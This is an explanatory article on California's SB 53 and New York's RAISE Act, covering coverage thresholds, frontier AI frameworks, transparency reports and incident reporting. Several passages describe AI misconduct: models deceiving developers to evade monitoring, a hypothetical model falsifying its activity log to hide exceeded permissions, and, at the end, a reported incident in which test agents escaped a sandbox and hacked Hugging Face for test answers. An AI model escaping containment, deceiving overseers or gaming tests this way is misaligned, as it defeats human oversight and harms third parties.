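# California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: Frontier AI Laws That Require Disclosure Without Approval

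## What are SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and whom do they cover?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are state laws on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. California enacted SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) in September 2025. New York enacted the RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in December 2025 and replaced its text in March 2026. Both laws require the largest AI developers to publish a document explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, publish a report whenever they release a new model, and tell the state about certain serious incidents. A large developer that breaks these rules, or departs from its own published document, can owe a civil penalty. Neither law requires a developer to get approval for a model or delay its release for official review.

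California's law was the first of its kind in the United States. Illinois has since become the third state to pass one, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute.

### Approval, notice and disclosure

Under an approval law, a product can't be sold until a regulator approves it. In the United States, for example, a drug maker submits its trial results to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether the drug can be sold. Under a notice-and-wait law, a company can go ahead after a waiting period unless the regulator steps in. Companies planning a large merger notify the federal antitrust agencies, usually wait thirty days, and can close the deal if the agencies do nothing. Under a disclosure law, the seller must publish certain facts, as food makers print calories on a label, but can start selling without approval or a waiting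 period.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are disclosure laws. Both the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that became the final RAISE Act, require a developer to publish its report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" deploying it. A developer can therefore release the report and the model at the same time.

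The label needs some qualifying, because both laws also require a large developer to comply with the safety document it publishes, called a frontier AI framework. If the framework rules out releasing a certain kind of model without certain safeguards, releasing such a model without them breaks the law. The laws therefore constrain conduct, but the developer writes the constraints. SB 53 does not prescribe particular standards for the disclosures, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains.

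New York adds a filing requirement that is closer to registering a business than to getting a drug approved. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a covered model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and pays toward the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, plus any other information the regulator requires on its form. The act contains no procedure for refusing a statement and no waiting period between filing and operating.

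Supporters of requiring disclosure without approval argue that policymakers don't yet know enough to write good technical rules, but that waiting for better evidence is also dangerous. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to resolve this dilemma, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check the claims. The statute provides for less checking than that description suggests. It has a state office review incident reports, but it assigns no agency to judge the quality of a company's framework. In November 2026, California's government recommended going much further, with safety standards set by the state, independent testing and emergency shutdown orders (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but these recommendations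 have not changed the law in force.

### Which models and which developers

The two laws define their core terms in nearly the same words, and almost everything in them depends on the term *frontier model*. To qualify, a model must first be a foundation model, one that its developer trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and made adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. A system that only plays chess would not qualify, however much computing went into it.

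The model's training must also have used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are individual arithmetic steps. A chip doing 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do 10^26, and ten thousand such chips running continuously would need about 116 days.

The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. Suppose a developer uses 8×10^25 operations to train a base model and another 3×10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1×10^26, so this is a frontier model, even though neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

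A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or has started training one, and that has used or intends to use the required computing power. Because intent counts, a company can become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run, well before it has a model to release. The definition also appears to exclude a firm that lightly fine-tunes someone else's huge model, since that firm has not itself used 10^26 operations.

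A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that shares an owner with it, so a small lab in a large corporate group can qualify.

To *deploy* a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Selling access through a website counts, and so does posting the model for anyone to download. It doesn't count as deployment if an outside group gets the model mainly to test it or help develop it, or if only the developer's own staff use it. A large developer's framework must still address the risks of internal use.

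The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State. It exempts accredited New York colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, and it also exempts Empire AI, a research consortium. SB 53 has no matching exemptions.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The frameworks and risk assessments are about *catastrophic risk*, and the statutory meaning is narrower than the everyday one. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

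- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition requires both a harm of the specified size and a specified route to it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an otherwise useful summary, lists the casualty and damage figures as one of four alternatives, which makes the definition look far wider than it is.

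Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to write malicious code, but personally picks the targets and supervises an attack that does $2 billion in damage. The harm is large enough, but on a plain reading the attack doesn't fit the second route because a human oversaw the conduct, and it fits neither of the others unless the model also escaped someone's control. Ten thousand separate frauds that add up to $1 billion probably wouldn't be covered either, since no single incident reaches that amount.

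The legislatures excluded some risks from the definition. A risk does not count if it comes from information that people could already find, in substantially similar form, somewhere other than a foundation model. Lawful activity of the federal government does not count either, and neither does harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares is not property damage, so losses from a stock market crash do not count toward the $1 billion. The legislatures also used the definition in defining *critical safety incident*, the term for the events that developers must report.

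### Why there are two tests

Computing power is a proxy for how dangerous a model might be, and revenue for how much paperwork its developer can handle. The California Legislature explained in its findings that it wanted warning of serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It conceded that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that new legislation might then be needed. During 2025, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, one of several changes that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed to opponents' concerns.

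An advantage of both measures is that a company can usually tell in advance whether it is covered. This is harder for outsiders to check, at least with computing power. In October 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins 2025) used outside analysts' estimates to report that only a few models exceeded the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* wrongly put the threshold several orders of magnitude above any existing training run.

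More seriously, the number of operations may be a poor guide to danger. Singer and Phillips-Robins cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models fell under the threshold even though US government testing found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Better algorithms could also let developers build more capable models with fewer operations.

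The revenue test has critics too. The Substack post *More on SB 53* points out that it counts all of a company's revenue, including income unrelated to AI. A large retailer could face the full duties as soon as it trains its first frontier model, while a specialist start-up with an equally capable model has only the light ones.

Brookings reports a related concern that companies will stop just short of 10^26 operations or restructure to stay under $500 million. The affiliate rule prevents much of the restructuring, because moving the lab into a subsidiary would not bring a company under the threshold. Stopping short on computing is harder to rule out, though a company that wants to compete at the frontier would probably lose more by limiting its computing than by publishing a document.

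To keep SB 53's thresholds from becoming outdated, California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

### Three invented developers

Three hypothetical companies operate in both states and have no affiliates whose revenue would affect how the laws apply. BigLab trained a general-purpose model with 3×10^26 operations and had $2 billion in revenue last year. Startup trained one with 2×10^26 operations and had $80 million in revenue. Conglomerate had $5 billion in revenue, but its best model took only 5×10^25 operations to train.

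| Duty | BigLab | Startup | Conglomerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Yes | No | No |
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | Yes, including summaries of risk assessments | Yes, basic facts only | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Yes | No | No |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | No |
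| File a disclosure statement and share the regulator's costs (New York only) | Yes | No | No |
| Refrain from retaliating against safety staff who report dangers (California only) | Yes | Yes | No |

BigLab passes both tests, so all the duties apply to it. Startup passes only the computing test, so it is a frontier developer but not a large one. It still has duties, but enforcement is weak because the attorneys general can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers. In California, a Startup employee who suffers retaliation can still sue. If a company with $600 million in revenue bought Startup, their revenues would be counted together, and Startup would become a large frontier developer with the same duties as BigLab.

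Conglomerate is by far the richest of the three, but it has no obligations under either law because revenue matters only once a company is a frontier developer. If it began a training run meant to use, say, 1.5×10^26 operations, it would become a large frontier developer that day.

### Dates and agencies

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 about two weeks after the legislature's final vote, and the law took effect at the start of 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's June 2025 bill, the RAISE Act, on the condition that the legislature pass agreed changes (a chapter amendment) that brought the text closer to California's. The New York dates below come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley.

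| Date | State | Event |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | New York | Legislature passes the June 2025 bill |
| September 29, 2025 | California | Governor signs SB 53 |
| December 19, 2025 | New York | Governor signs the June 2025 bill, with changes agreed |
| January 1, 2026 | California | SB 53 enters into force |
| March 27, 2026 | New York | Governor signs the chapter amendment, completing the final RAISE Act |
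| January 1, 2027 | New York | RAISE Act enters into force |

In California, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives incident reports and the confidential summaries about internal use. Only the state attorney general can sue a developer for civil penalties. SB 53 also provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research, if the state funds the work.

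New York gave the equivalent job to a new office inside its Department of Financial Services (DFS). The office receives the reports and disclosure statements and publishes a list of the large developers that have filed. It can also write regulations, while SB 53 lets Cal OES do so only to recognize equivalent federal reporting rules. The New York office can fine a large developer that fails to file its disclosure statement, and the attorney general sues over the other violations.

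New York's system for administering the RAISE Act is very new. Governor Hochul announced the AI oversight office's first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By mid-November, DFS had opened registration for large developers, who must register by January 1, 2027, and Attorney General Letitia James had announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

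## What must a developer publish, and when?

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website and a transparency report with each new model. Every few months, it must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from its own staff's use of its models. Rules on redaction and false statements apply throughout. California put these duties in section 22757.12 of its Business and Professions Code. New York's versions take effect on January 1, 2027, and the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) contains most of them in nearly identical words.

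### The frontier AI framework

SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A large frontier developer must write one, put it into practice, comply with it and publish it "clearly and conspicuously" on its website. The law has no grace period, so a rich company may need a framework on the day it starts its first frontier training run, before it has a finished model to test.

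The California Legislature listed ten topics that the framework must address, and New York's list is the same.

| Topic | What the developer must describe | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | How it builds national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the framework | How closely to follow them |
| Capability thresholds | How it defines the abilities that could make a model catastrophically risky, and how it checks for them | Where to set the thresholds and which tests to run |
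| Mitigations | How it applies safeguards in light of the test results | How strong the safeguards are |
| Release decisions | How it reviews the tests and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house | What result would stop a release |
| Outside assessors | How it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Whom to invite and how much access to give them |
| Updates | When it revisits the framework, and when a changed model needs a new transparency report | How big a change has to be |
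| Security | How it protects unreleased model weights from tampering or theft by insiders and outsiders | The level of protection |
| Incidents | How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | Its response plan, apart from the reports it owes the state |
| Internal governance | How it makes sure that its staff carry out the framework | Who is responsible for what |
| Internal use | How it assesses and manages risks from its own use of its models, including a model getting around oversight | How much testing to do before staff use a model |

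The model weights in the security row are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. That row covers only unreleased weights because weights that anyone can download don't need protection from theft.

The legislature told developers what to describe but specified nothing in the right-hand column: no maximum level of risk, no compulsory test and no minimum safeguard. The entry on release decisions comes closest to a safety test, because a developer must have some way of reviewing its results before it deploys a model. But the company's own managers can do the reviewing, and no result obliges them to hold the model back.

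Suppose two companies both worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. One sets its threshold at any measurable help to a person with a biology degree, and the other at guiding a complete beginner through every step. If they test equally capable models that fall between the two thresholds, the first company has to apply whatever safeguards it promised for its threshold, while the second can release its model without them, and both comply with SB 53. The state-set standards that the Governor of California has recommended would change this.

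A developer must comply with its own framework and might later break any precise promise it makes there, so its lawyers may well prefer vaguer ones. The first company in the example took on more legal risk than the second by being more careful.

The statute sets a low minimum. A framework that skips one of the ten topics does not comply. On a plain reading, a page stating that the company has no procedures would not comply either, because it would not be a set of protocols. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the duty more loosely, as explaining "whether and how" a developer assesses, mitigates and manages catastrophic risks.

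The laws are less clear about how much detail a framework needs. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required developers to describe their practices "in specific detail" and state to what extent outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments. The legislature dropped both requirements before passing the bill. New York's legislature restored some of the language. A framework there must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while one in California need only describe how the developer "approaches" it. It's hard to know how much weight a court would give the difference. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail among the choices California still has to make.

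The legislature found that the major developers had already been publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information. According to the legal and policy site Lawfare, the law formalizes what companies like Anthropic were doing and forces disclosure from labs that had not followed best practices, such as xAI.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 holds companies to their own commitments without a systematic way to verify that they keep them. The advocacy group expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This seems an accurate description of the text, which provides for no routine inspections or audits. But publishing the framework at least gives a journalist or an employee a written promise to compare with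 what the company did.

### Keeping the framework up to date

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It can therefore decide that the framework is still adequate and change nothing.

If the developer makes a material modification to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. New York has the same two rules. Neither legislature defined *material*, but removing a promised safeguard would surely qualify and correcting a typing error would not. The developer can change the framework, and even weaken it, without permission. No official decides whether its justification is good enough, so it might be sufficient to say that competitors have dropped the same practice.

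The 30-day deadline for publishing a change could make it unclear which version of a framework applies. Suppose a company's published framework promises outside testing of every model. On June 1 the company drops the promise, on June 10 it releases a model without outside testing, and on July 1 it publishes the new framework. The company met the deadline, but whether it complied with its framework on June 10 depends on whether the old, published version or the new, unpublished one applied that day, which the statute does not settle. The company's website also still showed the abandoned promise on June 10, which might make the page misleading. A cautious company would publish the change before releasing the model.

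### The transparency report

The framework covers a company's general practice, and the transparency report covers a particular model. Every frontier developer has to publish one on its website, whatever its revenue, when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The basic report contains seven items:

- the developer's website;
- a way for a person to contact the developer;
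- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

Startup, the hypothetical developer with $80 million in revenue, could fit all of this on one page, and none of it would have to address the model's dangers. If Startup had tested whether the model could help with chemical weapons and got worrying results, it could leave them out of the report, but it couldn't lie about them.

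A large frontier developer must add summaries of four more things:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
- the other steps it took to fulfill the framework for this model.

New York requires the same report from each group.

SB 53 requires only summaries, so a large developer can publish the main findings of a test and withhold the full data, the test questions and the outside evaluators' reports. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 draft would have required a developer to publish the results themselves, including those of outside assessors under contract. The developer would also have had to disclose how long the assessors had the model before release, whether they were independent and what limits it had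 placed on their work or on what they could tell the public. If a deployment would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer would have had to explain why it was going ahead.

The enacted law contains none of those provisions. A large developer must disclose the extent of outside involvement, and it may lawfully answer "none" unless it promised outside involvement in its framework. It must also report the results of its risk assessments, but it doesn't have to justify its decision to release the model.

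SB 53 and the RAISE Act both let developers publish the required information in a larger document, such as a system card or model card. AI companies commonly publish these reports, which are sometimes hundreds of pages long, with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and limits. SB 53 also encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in their disclosures but does not require it, while the RAISE Act does not include this encouragement.

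The committee gave two reasons for making the reports compulsory. Existing model cards varied so much in depth that readers could wrongly conclude that some models were safer than others. A company that tests thoroughly and publishes its findings can look worse than one that barely tests. The committee also adopted a comparison from the expert group that Governor Newsom had convened. The group compared AI companies to tobacco companies, which hid their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer, because AI companies, too, know more than anyone else about the risks of their products. How well a summary guards against concealment depends on how much the company puts in it.

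### When the report is due

A developer must publish the report before it deploys the model or at the same time. Lawfare's summary that developers publish "before deploying" is a little too strict. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 already allowed simultaneous publication, so that option did not come from the late bargaining over the bill.

The report is due on the day the developer deploys the model, which may be before the advertised launch. Selling early access to a few chosen customers counts as deployment, but giving the same firms access mainly to look for faults doesn't, so a developer can do that before the report is due. A test program could be hard to classify if customers also use the model for their ordinary work, because the classification depends on the program's primary purpose.

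It may be even harder to decide when an updated model is *substantially modified*. Neither law defines the phrase. Each large developer explains in its framework how it decides, so it has considerable control over how often it must report. For example, a company that improves its model slightly every two weeks may never find a substantial change if it compares each version with the one before, but it will probably find one within months if it compares each version with the last one it reported on. SB 53 does not require either method. Smaller frontier developers, which need no framework, must also interpret the phrase but don't have to publish their criteria.

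### Confidential summaries of internal use

Use by a company's own staff doesn't count as deployment, so a developer could run a powerful model in-house for months, perhaps to write software or design its next model, without publishing a transparency report on it. The committee thought this gap was important because the most serious risks may emerge well before release. For example, a model that can get around its developer's monitoring could do so before any customer has used it.

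Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must send Cal OES a private summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The summary is due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates to Cal OES in writing. New York has the same three-month default, but its office must agree to any other schedule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises companies to consider seeking such an agreement so that they can file less often.

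A company must summarize "any assessment" it makes, but SB 53 does not set how many assessments it must make or how thorough they must be, and leaves that to the company's framework. A company that promised an assessment before any extensive internal use will have more to send than one that promised a general review each year.

Developers can file the summaries through a secure online portal that also accepts incident reports, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. New York also keeps its summaries confidential.

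The July 2025 draft would have required developers to publish these assessments on their websites. The committee listed the change to confidential summaries among several that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. In its findings, the legislature justified the secrecy by saying that the assessments may contain information that could threaten public safety if disclosed. That is plausible for a description of how a model defeated a company's monitoring, for example, but less persuasive for the bare fact that a company had done an assessment and found a problem.

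It is also unclear what Cal OES will do with the summaries. SB 53 requires it to review developers' incident reports but not the summaries, and gives it no power to order changes because of the summaries. The law also lets Cal OES pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. By contrast, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that became the final RAISE Act, lets New York's office share the summaries with other government bodies and requires it to consider sending them to the attorney general where appropriate.

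### What a developer may leave out

A developer may redact the documents it publishes, including the framework and the transparency report, when this is necessary to:

- protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity;
- protect public safety or the national security of the United States;
- comply with federal or state law.

In California, a developer that redacts a published document must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. New York has the same rule.

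Suppose BigLab, the invented large developer, finds that its model can explain how to make a certain toxin more stable. It could publish that the model gives significant help with toxins, leave out the details, and note that it withheld a description of a laboratory method to protect public safety. Readers would know that something was missing and roughly why. If even naming the subject would help an attacker, BigLab could make the note vaguer.

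Trade secrets are likely to be the more disputed reason for redaction. A company might consider its test methods, its safeguards or the amount of computing power it used commercially valuable, and readers can't tell from a blacked-out paragraph whether that claim is fair. The developer alone makes the first decision about what to redact. SB 1047, the broader California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies. SB 53 has no such provision, so the attorney general would have to rely on general investigative powers or a lawsuit. The information should still exist because of the five-year retention rule.

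### False and misleading statements

California bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. New York has the same ban.

The ban also covers statements outside the required documents, such as those in a blog post, a sales presentation or testimony to a legislature. Suppose BigLab announces that independent experts tested its new model for catastrophic risks, when the experts looked only at cyberattacks and BigLab never let them test for biological weapons. Each word might be defensible, but the announcement would leave readers with a false belief about something important. Rounding 396 hours of testing up to 400 would also be inaccurate,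 but the difference is too small to matter.

A statement does not break the rule if the developer made it in good faith and it "was reasonable under the circumstances". If BigLab runs careful tests, concludes that its model can't help with a nuclear weapon and turns out to be wrong, the exception should protect it. If an executive sincerely says the same without asking whether anyone ran the tests, the statement may be honest but is probably not reasonable. The legislature added this exception late in 2025, and the committee counted it among the changes that narrowed the bill. The exception removes a reason for companies to say as little as possible, since they can be wrong about an uncertain subject without breaking the law. It also gives them an argument when someone challenges their claims.

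The prohibition covers statements, so it doesn't create a general duty to reveal what a company knows. Startup can stay silent about worrying results from its weapons tests. BigLab, however, must summarize its assessments and their results, and leaving out a bad result could make the summary misleading as well as incomplete.

### A release on a Tuesday

Suppose BigLab finishes testing a model on June 1, 2026. That evening, its managers review the results as its framework requires. At 10:00 the next morning, BigLab posts its transparency report and opens the model to customers at the same time. It sends its internal-use summaries to Cal OES at the end of each quarter.

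| Date in 2026 | What BigLab does | What California can see |
|---|---|---|
| January 1 | Has its framework on its website as SB 53 takes effect | BigLab's general approach to risk |
| March 31 | Sends a quarterly summary | Assessments of internal use of older models |
| April 20 | Assesses the new model for internal use and gives it to staff | Nothing new |
| June 1 | Finishes testing and reviews the results | Nothing new |
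| June 2, 10:00 | Publishes the report and releases the model | The report, at the same moment as the public |
| June 30 | Sends the next quarterly summary | The April assessment of internal use |

The release is lawful if the report is complete and BigLab has followed its framework. SB 53 sets no minimum time between the end of testing and the release, or between the report and the release.

At 9:59 on Tuesday, California officials have the developer's framework, which may not mention the new model, and a confidential summary from March that covers earlier models. They may not have seen any of the new model's test results. Cal OES will receive the summary of the April assessment four weeks after customers start using the model, although the developer's staff have been using it since April.

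BigLab must publish its transparency report and framework on its own website, but it doesn't have to send either to the state. If BigLab released the model in New York on the same timetable in 2027, that state would also have its disclosure statement, but no test results unless the New York office had asked for them. The office may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks, but the act itself doesn't require them to.

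Alarming results in the report would not change the outcome. BigLab could disclose that the model had crossed the company's threshold for biological weapons and release the model at the same time, provided its framework allowed this.

Small changes to this example would make the release unlawful. If BigLab had sold access to one customer on the previous Friday, the report would have been due that day. If it had released the model at 10:00 and posted the report at 10:05, the report would have been late. If BigLab had promised in its framework to give outside testers two weeks with the finished model, it would have had to wait until mid-June or change the framework and publish a justification.

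## Which incidents must be reported, and how fast?

Frontier developers must also report *critical safety incidents* to the state. This duty applies whatever a developer's revenue, and it covers both released models and those that only the developer's own staff have used. The California Legislature found timely reporting essential for keeping public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", but the narrow definition of a critical safety incident limits what they learn.

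### Four kinds of incident

California, New York and Illinois all define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. The definition has four categories:

| Category | What has to happen | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights | Someone gets into, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorization | A death or bodily injury |
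| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it, comes true | On a plain reading, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | A frontier model gets out of control | A death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

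Deception is the only category that can require a report before any harm occurs. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of BigLab's best model on March 1 and BigLab finds out the next day. The thieves can now run the model without its safeguards, but SB 53 doesn't require an incident report because nobody has died or been injured. If the thieves use the model to attack a hospital in December and a patient dies, the theft becomes a critical safety incident, but a warning would have been most useful nine months earlier.

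Under SB 53, a single injury, such as a broken arm, is enough harm for the compromised weights and loss of control categories. Property damage counts only toward catastrophic harm, and only above $1 billion. If a model escaped its developer's control and did $900 million in damage without injuring anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way the law specifies. SB 53's separate whistleblower rules use a wider definition, which includes compromised weights that lead to property damage of any size.

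State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, described the reporting duty more broadly while the bill was still changing than the enacted text does. In a 2025 committee hearing transcribed by the news site CalMatters, he gave loss of control of a model, biological weapon threats and major cyberattacks as examples of critical safety incidents. Under the enacted text, a threat or a cyberattack does not qualify by itself.

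The deception category has no injury requirement, but a developer must report only if all of these are true:

- a frontier model used deceptive techniques against its own developer;
- it did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring;
- this happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior;
- the way it happened demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A model that lies to a customer therefore doesn't qualify, and neither does one that behaves deceptively in a test designed to elicit deception. Developers run such tests by, for instance, giving a model a chance to switch off its monitoring and hide that it did so. Without the exception for tests, they might have to file a report each time a model behaved deceptively in one.

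The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to apply. SB 53 does not specify the baseline for measuring an increase in risk. It could be the developer's last risk estimate, the risk from its previous model, or the risk if the model did not exist. A developer that had already rated its model as very dangerous might argue that an alarming deception showed no increase in risk.

### When the clock starts

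In California, a developer must report to Cal OES within 15 days of "discovering the critical safety incident." A September 2025 California Assembly committee analysis described the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself, but discovery can come much later. The final RAISE Act allows 72 hours. According to the text quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, this period runs from a determination that an incident has occurred, or from when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

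| | California | New York, from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it |
| Who gets the report | Cal OES | The DFS office |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |

When the deadlines start could matter as much as how long they are. Suppose a BigLab engineer notices at 9:00 on Monday, March 1, 2027, that a model has written false entries in its activity log. By 9:00 on Wednesday, her team knows enough to reasonably believe that this was a critical safety incident. BigLab's managers formally reach that conclusion on March 10.

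New York's deadline is 9:00 on Saturday, March 6, before the managers have decided anything. California's is March 18 if BigLab "discovered" the incident when the team formed its reasonable belief, or March 25 if it did so when the managers reached their conclusion. SB 53 doesn't settle which date applies. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the reasonable-belief trigger as one of New York's improvements on California's law. The trigger makes it harder for a company to delay its report by delaying its conclusion.

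The 24-hour rule is also narrower than it looks. It applies when a developer discovers that a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk, so the event must already fit one of the four categories. If BigLab learned that the thieves who copied its weights planned an attack for the next morning, the rule would not apply on a plain reading, because the theft had not yet injured anyone and so would not count as a critical safety incident.

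In California, the 24-hour report goes to an authority appropriate to the incident, such as the police or a public safety agency, and not necessarily to Cal OES. The statute makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour one but does not specify whether a 24-hour report to the police replaces the later report to Cal OES, so a careful company would send both.

### What a report contains and who sees it

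Cal OES must provide a way to report four things:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

New York requires the same four items, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. BigLab could cover them in a paragraph saying that on March 1 a model in internal use falsified its activity log to hide that it had exceeded its permissions, and that BigLab considers this a critical safety incident because the same behavior could conceal a serious cyberattack. It would not have to attach the log. If BigLab learned more later, SB 53 would allow it to amend the report but not require it to. New York's reports could become more detailed, because its office can write rules and may consider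 additional reporting requirements, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes.

Members of the public can also report incidents in both states. This lets the victim of an attack alert the state, though the victim may not know that an AI model was responsible or whose model it was. In California, the public uses the same portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

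Like the summaries of internal use, incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, partly because disclosure could compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES and the attorney general may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The statute does not require them to share reports, although CalMatters (2025) said that legislators and the governor "will" receive them, possibly with trade secrets removed. New York's office can share reports with other government bodies, including the state's attorney general.

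Federal rules could eventually replace some of this reporting. If Cal OES finds that a federal law, regulation or guidance document has equivalent or stricter requirements, it can let developers comply with that instead. The federal rule doesn't have to require reports to California, so the state could stop receiving them. New York has a similar option but, according to Cooley, requires developers to send its office a copy of each federal report when they file it.

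The public will get a yearly summary from California. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the governor and legislature "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the last summary. The state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first one as due that day. With so few frontier developers, Cal OES may struggle to make the summary both anonymous and informative. If it had reviewed only one incident, almost any detail could identify the company. The summary only has to cover events that meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so Cal OES could leave out the best-known AI incident of 2026.

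### The Hugging Face breach

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing AI models and data sets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents responsible were running on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one.

OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the filters that normally block such activity, so that it could measure their full ability, and had confined the agents to an isolated environment. The agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without any human telling them to. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's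 AI Law*. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence of access to its own customers' data or of broad access to Hugging Face customers' data.

Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the breach did not fit the categories for compromised weights, catastrophic harm or loss of control, even if OpenAI did lose control of its models in the ordinary sense. Arnold and Llerena therefore tested the breach against the deception category, and found it unclear whether it met any of the requirements.

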